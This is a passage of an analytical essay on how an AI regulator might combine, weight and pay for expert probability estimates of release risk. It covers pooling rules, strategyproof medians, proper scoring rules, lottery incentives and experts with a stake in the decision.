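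Extremizing can help because experts may have different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip land heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If both saw the same flip, their combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the combined forecast should be 3/4, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can produce.

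For rare disasters, however, pushing the result away from 50% can be a serious mistake. Suppose two experts both start by thinking an incident is 2% likely, and each finds a separate warning sign that raises their estimate to 6%. Each sign multiplies the odds by about 3.1, so together they raise the probability to about 17%. A common form of extremizing multiplies the average log odds by a fixed number. With a multiplier of 1.5, the two reports of 6% become a combined estimate of 1.6%. The combined estimate should instead move further from the experts' starting point of 2%, which here means upwards.

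The regulator could ask its experts for their starting points and make the correction itself. But its panel used IDEA, so the experts heard about each other's warning signs before giving their second estimates. Extremizing those estimates would count the same evidence twice.

*Every pooling rule has its world* works out when each pooling formula is exactly right. For example, plain averaging of log odds is right when two experts repeat the same evidence. It is also right when they have separate evidence and each reports log odds twice as large as they should be, because averaging cancels the exaggeration. Experts on AI are probably overconfident, but nobody knows by how much.

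For this regulator, I would start from the mean, because the experts come from different professions and any one of them may have seen something the others missed.

 That choice has a price, because the mean is also the easiest of these rules to push upwards.

### Why a majority saying "unlikely" is not a low probability

A vote records whether each expert's estimate is above or below a cutoff, but not by how much. If the cutoff is 10%, and three experts say 9% and two say 40%, the majority is below it but the mean is 21.4%. A badly placed cutoff makes this problem worse, as in Anthropic's survey, where the lowest answer was "under 50%".

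Even a unanimous vote at the right threshold can mislead. The two experts who each found a warning sign and estimated 6% would both vote for release, although their combined evidence implies 17%.

The median has the same weaknesses. With an odd number of experts, the median is above 10% exactly when a majority of the reports are, so comparing the median with the threshold is the same as holding a vote. (The EU panel's majority rule for alerts works in a similar way if members vote according to their own estimates.)

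A vote or a median makes most sense when the experts have seen much the same evidence and some of the reports may be mistakes. A mistake like the one in the ransomware study, where one expert apparently overlooked the baseline, can shift a mean a lot but usually has little effect on a median.

The regulator can also require fewer votes. It could delay if at least two of the five experts put the risk above 10%, which is the same as comparing the second-highest report with the threshold. The second-highest report is 15%, so the regulator would delay. Under this rule, one mistaken expert can't cause a delay alone, but two worried experts can do so without persuading a third.

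### Weighting experts by test questions

All these rules give every expert equal weight, though some may be much better judges than others. Roger Cooke, who ran the study of overconfident space scientists, developed a way to measure how good each expert's judgement is. The experts answer test questions from their own field. The staff know the answers or soon will, and they give more weight to experts who do better.

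*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness. In 2016, American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella, and 200 were positive. Each of 48 experts estimated the number of positives, giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the answer nine times in ten.

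Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain how the answers become weights:

1. The staff calculate each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss seven or more of ten answers with 90% ranges only about nine times in a million, so somebody who does this scores almost zero.
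2. They calculate how informative the expert's ranges are. Narrow ranges score higher.
3. They multiply the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their combined score.

The regulator rarely learns the answers to the questions it cares about, so researchers check the method on the test questions instead. They calculate the weights from about 80% of those questions and see how well the weighted panel does on the rest. Colson and Cooke found that it beat an equally weighted panel in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and the weighted panel did better in 42 of them.

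The weighted panels won on the combined score because their ranges were narrower. On statistical accuracy alone they did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly accurate panel would average 0.5. A regulator that wants to know whether the true value is above or below 10% may not gain much from a narrower range.

Much of the improvement in best guesses also came from combining the experts' full ranges instead of averaging their middle estimates. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the middle estimates, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with the weighted method and 1.46 times as large as when they combined the full ranges with equal weights. Weighting therefore reduced the error by only about another 12%. On the ground beef question, the average of the middle estimates was 533, while the weighted and equal-weight combinations of the full ranges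 were both close to 200.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers. Earlier tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and two analyses by Lin and Cheng disagreed. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests, which left out one question at a time, were biased against weighting. The evidence that experts really differ is better. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, members differed much less than in the real panels, so luck alone can't explain the real differences.

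Good test questions about new AI risks are hard to find because they must resemble the real question and have answers that can be established soon. The regulator could ask how a new model will score on a hacking test, or how many large insurance claims for cyberattacks companies made last quarter. The first question favours people who test models and the second favours insurers, but neither measures skill at judging whether an AI model will lead to a billion-dollar attack. The records are also poor. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe pointed out that damage estimates vary greatly between sources, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part.

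A better source of test questions may be experiments that compare how people perform a task with and without AI. Murray and colleagues want to record predictions of such results in advance to check their own risk estimates, and a panel could do the same. But with perhaps ten questions, the weights would be rough. Suppose the experts who said 4% and 15% each get half the weight and the others get none. The result is 9.5%, and the regulator releases the model. If they get 40% and 60% of the weight instead, the result is 10.6%, and the regulator delays the release.

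Experts may also resent being tested, as Baret and colleagues warn. Language models don't pose this problem, and they can answer hundreds of test questions cheaply. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that they gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable members, though not the best result on every measure. For the human panel, equal weights are safer until there are test questions clearly relevant to the decision.

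### Rules that resist exaggeration

Suppose the expert who believes 15% wants the panel's figure to be as close to 15% as possible. If the regulator uses the mean, the expert has a reason to exaggerate, because an honest report produces 13.2% while a report of 24% produces exactly 15%.

Using the median removes that reason. The median is 5%, and it stays there if the expert raises their report from 15% to 90%. Lowering the report below 5% could only move the median further from what the expert wants. The expert therefore gains nothing by lying, and the regulator doesn't have to pay for honesty or wait to learn whether an incident happens.

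*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) builds on a result by the economist Hervé Moulin. Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule that treats experts equally takes the median of the experts' reports and some fixed numbers. With five experts, four fixed numbers are enough if the rule must also accept any figure on which all the experts agree.

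| Fixed numbers | Median of all nine numbers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 5% (the middle report) | Release |
| 0%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 15% (the second-highest report) | Delay |
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 20% | Delay |

A regulator can therefore be as cautious as it likes without giving these experts a reason to exaggerate, as long as it chooses the fixed numbers beforehand.

Laraki and Varloot extend this from single probabilities to whole distributions, such as each expert's probabilities for different amounts of damage. Their condition, level-strategyproofness, applies to the probability that damage stays below a given level. No expert can bring the panel's figure for any level closer to their own belief by misreporting, so nobody needs to know in advance which level the regulator will care about.

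One of their methods takes the experts' median probability that damage will stay below each level. Suppose three experts assign probabilities to no serious damage (below $1 billion), damage of $1 billion to $10 billion, and damage above $10 billion. The first gives 100%, 0% and 0%, the second 80%, 20% and 0%, and the third 80%, 0% and 20%. Taking the median of each category would give 80%, 0% and 0%, which doesn't add up to 100%. The method instead uses the median probability that damage stays below $1 billion, which is 80%, and below $10 billion, which is 100%. The panel's distribution is then 80%, 20% and 0%.

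That distribution makes sense, but it omits the third expert's warning about damage above $10 billion. Laraki and Varloot prove that this is partly unavoidable. When damage can take any value in a range, no level-strategyproof rule that respects unanimous opinions can always keep every possibility that some expert takes seriously.

Their other main method, the proportional one, uses the evenly spaced fixed numbers in the last row of the table. It represents minorities better. If five experts are each certain of a different outcome, each outcome gets 20%. But it gives odd results when a small panel judges a rare disaster. If no report is above 20%, the result is the highest report, so one expert who says 11% can delay the model alone.

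All these guarantees depend on experts wanting the panel's figure to be close to what they believe. A scientist who wants the panel to get the answer right may want that, but a shareholder who wants the model released doesn't. Suppose the honest reports would be 4%, 5%, 12%, 12% and 15%, and one of the experts who believes 12% owns shares in the developer. The honest median is 12%, so the regulator would delay the release. If the shareholder reports 0% instead, the median falls to 5% and the regulator releases the model. The shareholder accepts a figure further from their own belief because it gets the model released.

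### Keeping the disagreement visible

A mean of 13.2% could come from these five reports or from five experts who all said 13.2%. If the regulator trusts the mean and must choose between release and delay today, it should make the same choice in both cases. But the difference matters if the regulator can still look for more evidence. Removing the 40% report lowers the mean to 6.5%, while removing the 2% report raises it to 16%. Before spending $100 million on a delay, the regulator should find out what the expert who said 40% knows.

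The regulator should therefore publish the anonymous estimates, the result of the rule it chose in advance, and the results of one or two other rules. Readers can then see when the decision depended on the rule, and the regulator can't quietly pick the rule that gives the answer it wants.

Staff can also lose the disagreement between experts by averaging their estimates too early. Suppose a disaster requires three steps. One expert estimates their probabilities at 80%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 20%, and another at 20%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to 1%. The mean of the two overall probabilities is 10.5%. If the staff average each step first, they get 50%, 30% and 50%, which multiply to 7.5%, and the decision changes. Murray and colleagues avoid this in their cyberattack models by picking one expert at random, running all of that expert's estimates through the model, and repeating the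 process many times.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is another common mistake. Cooke and colleagues describe one expert whose range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is probably wrong.

More evidence won't settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts disagreed about who was vulnerable to AI risks, which is largely a question of fact, and about who should be responsible for them, which is largely a question of values. For factual disputes, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a way to resolve the dispute. Disagreement about the size of a risk may not affect the choice of safeguard, since, as Jackson and colleagues note, two risk models can give very different figures for the damage even when the same safeguard would reduce it most in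 both.

### Staged release

The choice of rule matters so much here partly because the regulator has only two options. Suppose it could also order a staged release, which gives a few vetted customers access to the model before others. If this costs $20 million and halves the risk, its expected cost is $20 million plus half of p × $1 billion, which makes it the cheapest option whenever p is between 4% and 16%.

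| Panel's estimate | Full release | Staged release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (median) | $50 million | $45 million | $100 million |
| 8.1% (geometric mean of odds) | $81 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| 13.2% (mean) | $132 million | $86 million | $100 million |

All three rules now give the same recommendation, even if the highest report falls from 40% to 20%. The early customers may also reveal problems in time for the regulator to stop the wider release.

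The regulator would have to ask the experts a third question, about the risk under a staged release, because the calculation depends on how much risk the stages remove. If they removed only a tenth of it, a staged release would never have the lowest expected loss. With the staged option, the regulator now has two thresholds, at 4% and 16%, and a small change in an estimate near either one can still change the decision.

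It could go further and let the number of customers fall smoothly as the panel's estimate rises. Small errors and small lies would then have small effects. But almost every lie would have some effect, whereas with a single sharp threshold, only the few lies that move the estimate across it change the decision.

Some releases can't happen in stages. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. For these releases, the regulator has to choose between approval and delay.

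## Paying experts for accuracy

The regulator's five experts have so far had no financial reason to report what they believe, or to work hard on forming a belief. The regulator could pay them according to how accurate their reports are. Suppose for now that no expert gains or loses from the decision, and that everyone will eventually learn whether the incident happened.

The most obvious formula, which deducts pay in proportion to the gap between the report and the outcome, gives experts a reason to misreport. Suppose each expert gets $10,000, minus $100 for every percentage point between the report and the outcome (100% if the incident happens and 0% if it doesn't). An expert who believes 5% and reports r expects to lose $10,000 × [0.05(1 − r) + 0.95r], which is smallest when r is zero. To maximize expected pay, the expert should therefore report 0%, and so should anyone else who thinks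 the incident is less than 50% likely, including the other members of the invented five-person panel.

### Why squaring the error rewards honesty

The regulator can fix this by charging for the square of the error, which turns the Brier score into a payment rule. If the scale is $10,000, an expert receives $10,000 × [1 − (o − r)²], where o is again 1 for an incident and 0 for none. For an expert with belief q, the expected value of the squared error is

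q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (q − r)²

The expert can't change q(1 − q), which comes from uncertainty about the incident. The other term, (q − r)², is zero only if r equals q, so a misreport lowers the expert's expected payment by (q − r)² times the scale. A proper scoring rule is a formula that bases payment on the report and the outcome, and gives an expert with no stake the highest expected payment for reporting honestly.

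The penalty is reasonable for large misreports but tiny for small ones. An expert who believes 40% and reports 4% loses $1,296 on average. One who believes 1% and reports 0.1%, also understating the risk tenfold, loses an average of $10,000 × 0.009², or 81 cents. To make that misreport cost $1,000, the regulator would have to raise the scale from $10,000 to more than $12 million per expert. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that forecasts of extreme risks will be poor if the scoring rule gives people no reason to distinguish finely between very low probabilities.

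The logarithmic rule does better at this. It pays by the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to whatever happened, and with a scale of B dollars a misreport costs, on average,

B × [q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))]

This depends heavily on the ratio of q to r, so a tenfold understatement is expensive even when both numbers are small. But the penalties have no limit. At a scale of $10,000, an expert who reported 0.1% would owe about $69,000 if the incident happened, and one who reported 0% would owe an infinite amount. No regulator could collect that, but it could refuse reports below 0.1% or above 99.9% and shrink the scale until all payments fall between zero and $10,000.

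| Report | Quadratic, no incident | Quadratic, incident | Logarithmic, no incident | Logarithmic, incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $20 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 1% | $9,999 | $199 | $9,987 | $3,334 |
| 5% | $9,975 | $975 | $9,927 | $5,664 |
| 15% | $9,775 | $2,775 | $9,766 | $7,255 |
| 40% | $8,400 | $6,400 | $9,262 | $8,675 |

Under this limited version, an expert who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% loses about $20. That is 25 times the quadratic penalty, but still too little to worry anyone.

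### Scoring rules as collections of bets

A regulator can offer an expert a ticket that pays $20,000 if the incident happens. The expert reports a probability, the regulator then draws a price at random between zero and $20,000, and the expert buys the ticket if the price is below the reported probability times $20,000. An expert who believes the probability is 5% values the ticket at $1,000. Reporting more than 5% risks overpaying, and reporting less risks missing a bargain, so they should report exactly 5%.

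If the regulator pays the average profit over all possible prices instead of drawing one, the payment follows the quadratic rule with a $10,000 scale, apart from a sum that doesn't depend on the report. An expert who believes the probability is 1% but reports 0.1% misses only the tickets priced between $20 and $200. Such a price comes up 0.9% of the time and the average missed profit is $90, so the expert loses the same 81 cents on average.

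*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) showed that proper scoring rules are mixtures of simple two-way decisions like this one, each with its own threshold. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, a misreport lowers the expert's expected score by the total of |t − q| × w(t) over all the thresholds between the belief q and the report. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule uses the weight 1/[t(1 − t)], which grows without limit near 0 and 1.

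Leonard Savage had already described proper rules in 1971 using a curve that shows an honest expert's expected pay for each possible belief. The curve bends upwards. An expert who misreports has the expected pay given by the straight line that touches the curve at the false report. Everywhere else that line lies below the curve, so misreporting lowers the expert's expected pay. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) connects the curve to the description in terms of decision thresholds by showing that the more sharply the curve bends at some probability, the more decisions have their thresholds near it.

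The choice of scoring rule should therefore depend on which decisions the forecast will inform. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a house fire. People would buy much more insurance if the probability of a fire were 1% than if it were 0.01%, but hardly anybody would act differently if it were one in a million rather than one in ten million. Even the logarithmic rule, which suits rare events better than the quadratic one, gives too much weight to the difference between those two smaller probabilities.

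A regulator with a threshold of 10% could draw ticket prices only between 5% and 20% of the ticket's value. An expert who believed 12% and reported 8% would then lose about $107 instead of $16. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) derive a simple way to calculate such scores: move every report outside the range to its nearest end, then score it. They tested this method on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors recommend a preventive drug when a patient's risk is above a threshold somewhere between 1.66% and 3%. One model had a much worse Brier score over all thresholds than the others (0.0415 against 0.0263) but did best within the range that doctors use.

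The narrow version doesn't penalise misreports outside its range, so an expert who believes 4% could report 0.1% without lowering their expected pay. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (Sharma, 2026) keeps a minimum weight on every threshold and puts only the rest on the thresholds that matter, so that honesty is always strictly best. If the regulator spread half the weight evenly and put half between 5% and 20%, an expert who believed 12% would lose $61 on average by reporting 8%, and one who believed 1% would lose 41 cents by reporting 0.1%.

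Concentrating the payment also has a limit when there is one exact threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the regulator follows a single expert, who believes 9.9% but reports 10.1%. The regulator spends $100 million on a delay to avoid an expected loss of $99 million, so the lie costs the regulator $1 million, but under the quadratic rule it costs the expert only 4 cents. Sharma proves that no weighting with a finite value at the threshold can keep the expert's penalty in proportion to the regulator's loss, because the loss shrinks with the size of the misreport while the penalty shrinks with its square.

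Putting all the weight on 10% means offering one bet and asking only whether the expert would take it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) shows how to turn any decision into a proper scoring rule by paying for the action that is best under the reported belief, and a yes-or-no decision gives a one-bet rule like this. For a panel that averages its reports, the weight should instead cover the whole range from about 1% to 50%. The regulator compares 10% with the mean of five reports, so the report at which one expert changes the decision depends on the other four. If the other four average 5%, that threshold is 30%, and if they average 12%, it is 2%. The experts can't know the threshold in advance.

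### Paying for effort

An expert who reports honestly may still put in little effort. In the earlier example, a three-week test would change the expert's estimate from 5% to either 30% or 1%. Under the quadratic rule, the expert earns an average of $9,525 for honestly reporting 5% without the test and $9,625 with the test, so the three weeks of work add an average of $100.

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the rule that maximizes the difference in expected pay between doing the work and not doing it, when payments have a fixed maximum. The idea came from their own teaching, where the standard rules didn't give students enough reason to put real work into grading each other's assignments. They assume that the expert either does the work or doesn't, and that everybody knows what the expert would believe without it.

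The best rule then puts all the weight on that starting belief. For a starting belief of 5% and a maximum payment of $10,000, it works like this:

- An expert who says "above 5%" gets $10,000 if the incident happens and nothing if it doesn't.
- An expert who says "below 5%" gets $526 if there is no incident and nothing if there is one.

An expert who does no work expects $500 from either answer. After the test, the same expert expects $3,000 from saying "above" if the result is 30%, or $521 from saying "below" if it is 1%. The average is $863, so the test is now worth $363 to the expert, more than three times as much as under the quadratic rule. Economists call such rules V-shaped because expected pay plotted against belief forms a V. Here the V is lopsided, and its lowest point is at 5%, the expert's belief before the test, so an expert who does no work has the lowest expected pay possible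 under the rule.

With this rule alone, the regulator can't tell whether an expert believes 6% or 60%. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of an ordinary proper scoring rule restores a strict incentive to report the exact number. A harder problem for the regulator is that its experts start with different beliefs. An expert who starts at 15% can say "above" and expect to earn $1,500 without opening a file.

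Putting the lowest point at the regulator's threshold of 10% is a reasonable alternative for a single expert. In the example, the test is then worth about $307 to the expert. Work that could never move the estimate past 10% earns nothing, which is right if that work could never change the decision.

V-shaped rules are best only in some models of effort. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) finds that when experts learn gradually, moving the rule's lowest point away from the starting belief can keep them working longer, and that in some cases the best rule isn't V-shaped. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) identifies conditions under which the quadratic and logarithmic rules are best. Li and colleagues show that the quadratic rule can fall arbitrarily far short of the best one when the work reveals little. But they also show that if the designer doesn't know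 the starting belief, no other rule can guarantee more than 32 times the incentive that the quadratic rule guarantees. This bound is loose, but it means the quadratic rule is less bad than it looks for a regulator that knows little about its experts.

The most practical result concerns panels with many questions. Suppose an expert has to estimate ten steps of a cyberattack, and a week's research will probably settle about one of them, though nobody knows in advance which. If the regulator averages the pay over all ten, what the expert learns affects only a tenth of the pay. If the expert may choose after the research which answer to be paid for, most of the incentive to do the research remains.

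### Risk aversion, lotteries and prizes

All these calculations assume that experts care only about their average pay. Most people dislike risk, and under the quadratic rule they can reduce it by reporting a probability closer to 50%. Suppose an expert values money by its square root, so that $10,000 is only twice as good as $2,500, and thinks about this payment separately from the rest of their wealth. If the expert believes the probability is 5%, their best report is about 10.5%. That difference is enough to move a single expert's report across the regulator's threshold, even if the expert has no wish to influence the decision.

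The usual remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. An expert who reports a 5% chance of an incident would have a 99.75% chance of winning if none occurs and a 9.75% chance if one does. Because there are only two possible payments, an expert who prefers winning to losing should maximise their overall chance of winning, however much they dislike risk, and they do that by reporting honestly.

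A prize for the most accurate forecaster is much more dangerous. Suppose the regulator gives $10,000 to whichever of the five experts comes closest on this one question, and splits ties. The lowest report wins if there is no incident and the highest wins if there is one, so the experts on the invented panel who said 4%, 5% and 15% can't win. If four experts report 0%, the fifth is certain to get $2,000 by also reporting 0%, while any higher report wins the $10,000 only if the incident happens. The fifth expert should therefore report 0% unless they think the incident is more than 20% likely. The regulator could get five reports of 0% even if every expert believes the probability is 15%.

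Asking more questions would reduce the problem, but an expert who is behind near the end would still have a reason to gamble on an extreme report. The regulator can keep the single prize and restore the incentive to report honestly by choosing the winner in a weighted lottery. Each expert's chance of winning would be 20%, plus a fifth of the difference between their own quadratic score and the average score of the other four. The five chances always add up to 100%, and an expert can raise their chance only by raising their own expected score.

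The regulator could also pay every expert according to the accuracy of the panel's average. Each expert would then have the motive described earlier, to exaggerate so that the average moves towards their own belief. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, uses this motive deliberately. When forecasters share much of their information, a simple average counts the shared part too heavily, and experts who anticipate this can correct it by exaggerating what only they know. The average may then be better, but the individual reports no longer show what each expert believes, so the regulator can't check the experts' calibration or combine the reports in another way.

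### When students learned how they would be paid

Payment by lottery became popular with experimental economists because it should work for almost anyone. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it does. They recruited about 60 students at the University of Pittsburgh for each version of the experiment. A computer chose a red or a blue urn with a stated probability, such as three chances in ten for red, and the students reported the probability that it had chosen red. Their chance of winning $8 depended on their report. Since the experimenters had told them the right answer, an honest student only had to repeat it.

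All the students learned that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. Some also saw exactly how each possible report would change that chance, and these students misreported much more often.

| What students knew about the payment | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| That, and how the prize draw worked, without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
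| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

In the group that saw the exact chances, false reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average, and more of them moved towards 50% than towards the nearer extreme. If a student knew that red had an 80% chance, reporting 70% instead would cut the chance of winning after red from 96% to 91% but raise it after blue from 36% to 51%. Because blue is much less likely, the false report lowers the overall chance of winning, though only from 84% to 83%. A student who overlooked how unlikely blue was could mistake the larger gain after blue for a good trade, and would lose little by doing so.

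In another version, students learned the chances gradually from their results, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Explaining the payments also made misreporting worse under the ordinary quadratic rule. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed that reports shifted towards the centre.

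Such errors can change the conclusion of a study. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest. Among students who didn't see the payment figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant.

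AI experts may understand probability better than students playing for $8, and their situation is different. But the temptation to misreport is even stronger for rare events. If an expert believes the probability of an incident is 1% but reports 11%, their chance of winning rises from 2% to 21% if an incident occurs and falls only from 99.99% to 98.79% if none does. Given their 1% belief, this lowers their overall chance of winning by one percentage point and puts the report above the regulator's threshold.

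Hiding the formula would be awkward for a public body, and people who don't know the scoring rule may guess wrongly what to aim for. Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 of 39 studies that claimed to show biased decisions had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. The version that explained the draw without figures is a good compromise. The regulator could explain the random ticket price in words, say truthfully that honesty pays best, and put the formula in an appendix. When Danz and colleagues offered the details on request, one of 60 students asked for them.

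Another suggestion is to ask experts for less precise answers, such as whether their belief is above a cutoff, so that the regulator can attach a clear reward to each answer. That works when the regulator compares one person's belief with one threshold, but it doesn't suit a panel that needs exact numbers to average.

### Does accuracy pay improve expert forecasts?

The evidence that pay makes experts more accurate is thin. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which paying for accuracy worked better than not paying. In a survey of inflation expectations, the average forecast fell from 6.1% to 2.7% when participants could earn more by being accurate, which brought it closer to professional forecasts. But the participants were members of the public, who may otherwise have answered without thinking, and an expert who already takes the question seriously has less room to improve.

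Results from people with relevant training are less encouraging. When 561 farm advisers, economists and students predicted how willing European farmers were to take risks, neither a prize for the best prediction nor payment for accuracy made much difference, though incentives may have made the predictions slightly less noisy. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, compared elaborate payment schemes with simply asking people online and found that the schemes' theoretical advantages didn't always produce better answers. *Predicting Experimental Results* found that people who put more effort into forecasts tended to be somewhat more accurate, but mainly if they weren't experts. None of these studies tested whether a bonus would persuade a specialist to spend another week on a rare AI risk, which is what matters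 most to the regulator.

### Flat fees, bonuses and unpaid service

A flat fee pays experts for their time, and a careful elicitation like the ransomware study takes a lot of it. If the panel is unpaid, it will be easier to recruit people whose employers cover their time, and those employers include companies with an interest in the result as well as universities. A fee makes the panel less dependent on those employers. The regulator can also make the fee conditional on attendance and written reasons, which it can check long before it learns whether anyone was right. But a flat fee doesn't reward experts for doing more than the minimum.

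The main objection to adding a bonus is that payment may crowd out public spirit. Somebody who serves from a sense of duty may start to treat the panel as a job and do only as much as the money seems to justify. Karger and colleagues side with psychologists who think this happens only in narrow conditions, such as when people take the reward as a sign that the task is unpleasant or immoral. In their view, a reward that honours achievement can strengthen motivation. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, tested 18 ways of motivating people and found that even a very low rate of pay did not reduce effort. Many of the 208 experts who forecast the results had wrongly expected that it would. Still, the participants were doing a routine task they had signed up for to earn money, so the study doesn't settle how a professor would respond to a bonus for public service.

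Rules also limit how public bodies can pay experts. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act, for example, caps committee members' pay at a rate from the civil service scale, and the EU's panel is paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests. Rules written for daily rates may not allow a bonus that depends on an event two years later, and an agency would struggle to collect a penalty from an expert. Bonuses could also cause political problems. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reported 40% would collect $6,400 after a billion-dollar cyberattack, while one who reported 5% would get $975. Even if the formula is sensible, a newspaper could describe the first expert as having profited from the attack.

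The wait for payment also matters, because under the deadlines in the regulator's question, the experts might not receive their bonuses until two and a half years after the release. If the regulator delays the model, nobody will learn what the release would have caused, so the regulator would need another way to reward accuracy, such as larger payments in the cases where it does allow a release.

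The regulator would get more for its money by paying a flat fee for work on the main question and bonuses for accuracy on short questions that are settled quickly, such as how the model will score on a new hacking test. The Brier scores of the two rain forecasters described earlier differed by 0.09. On 20 short questions, each with a quadratic scale of $1,000, the same difference would earn the better forecaster $1,800 more. Running the three-week test on the main question earned an expert $100 on a $10,000 scale. But the bonuses would reward experts for improving at the short questions, and an expert who can predict next month's test score may be no better than the others at judging whether criminals will cause a billion-dollar loss.

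## Experts who gain or lose from the decision

Scoring rules reward honesty only in experts who don't care what the regulator does. An expert who wants a delay will weigh the value of the delay against the pay lost by lying, which can be very small.

Suppose four of the five experts put the chance that the release would lead to an incident at 2%, 4%, 5% and 15%. The fifth knows these reports and believes the chance is 20%. Assume for now that everybody will learn whether the release would have led to an incident, even if the regulator delays it. An honest report would make the mean 9.2%, and the regulator, which delays at 10%, would release the model. A report of 24% would raise the mean to 10%, and the regulator would delay. Under the quadratic rule with a scale of $10,000, this lie lowers the expert's expected pay by $10,000 × 0.04² = $16, so an expert who values the delay at more than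 $16 does better by lying. The regulator then spends $100 million to avoid an expected loss of $92 million, which leaves it $8 million worse off.

Hiding a danger is also cheap, because a report can't go below 0%. An expert who believes the probability is q loses at most $10,000 × q² by underreporting, even with a report of 0%. That is $100 for a belief of 10% and $25 for a belief of 5%. The shareholder who believes 10% and reports 2% loses $64. Under the limited logarithmic rule, an expert who believes 10% and reports 0.1% would lose about $530, which is still very little to somebody with a large shareholding.

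### Replacing the threshold with a slope

Now suppose the regulator can choose how long to delay. It doesn't delay if the mean is 5% or less, and it delays a full year if the mean is 15% or more. Between those two values, the delay rises in a straight line, so one extra percentage point on one expert's report raises the mean by 0.2 points and lengthens the delay by 2% of a year, or about a week.

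Suppose a full year's delay is worth $500 to the last expert, and shorter delays are worth proportionally less. If the expert exaggerates by x, they gain $500 × 2x from the longer delay and lose $10,000 × x² in expected pay. Their net gain is largest when x is 0.05, so they report 25% instead of 20%. This raises the mean from 9.2% to 10.2% and the delay from 42% of a year to 52%. With the sharp threshold, the same expert would have caused a full year's delay where there would otherwise have been none.

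The sharp threshold sometimes limits the expert's influence better. A $500 stake makes a lie of up to 22 points worthwhile, which moves the mean by about 4.5 points. This expert can therefore change a sharp decision only if the honest mean is between 5.5% and 10%. Under the graded rule, the expert can add about five weeks almost anywhere between 5% and 15%. But if the honest mean is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the expert adds an average of more than five months under the sharp threshold and at most five weeks under the graded rule.

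The graded rule can waste money even if every expert is honest. If the costs and benefits of a delay are proportional to its length, the best choice is always either no delay or a full year. The worst case with honest experts is a mean of 7.5%, where the graded rule imposes a three-month delay that costs $25 million and prevents an expected loss of $18.75 million, a waste of $6.25 million. If one expert has a $500 stake in delay, the worst-case waste is $9 million under the graded rule and about $45 million under the sharp one. A regulator that expects stakes of this size should probably choose the graded rule.

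Keeping the final reports private has a similar effect to grading. Suppose the last expert doesn't know the other reports and thinks the honest mean is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%. Each extra point on their report then raises the chance of a full delay by two percentage points. By the same calculation as before, the best lie is again 5 points, which raises the chance of a delay by 10 percentage points. The regulator gets this protection without any half-measures. The protection is weaker under IDEA, because the experts have seen one another's first estimates and can guess roughly where the final mean will be.

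### Cancelling a stake the regulator knows

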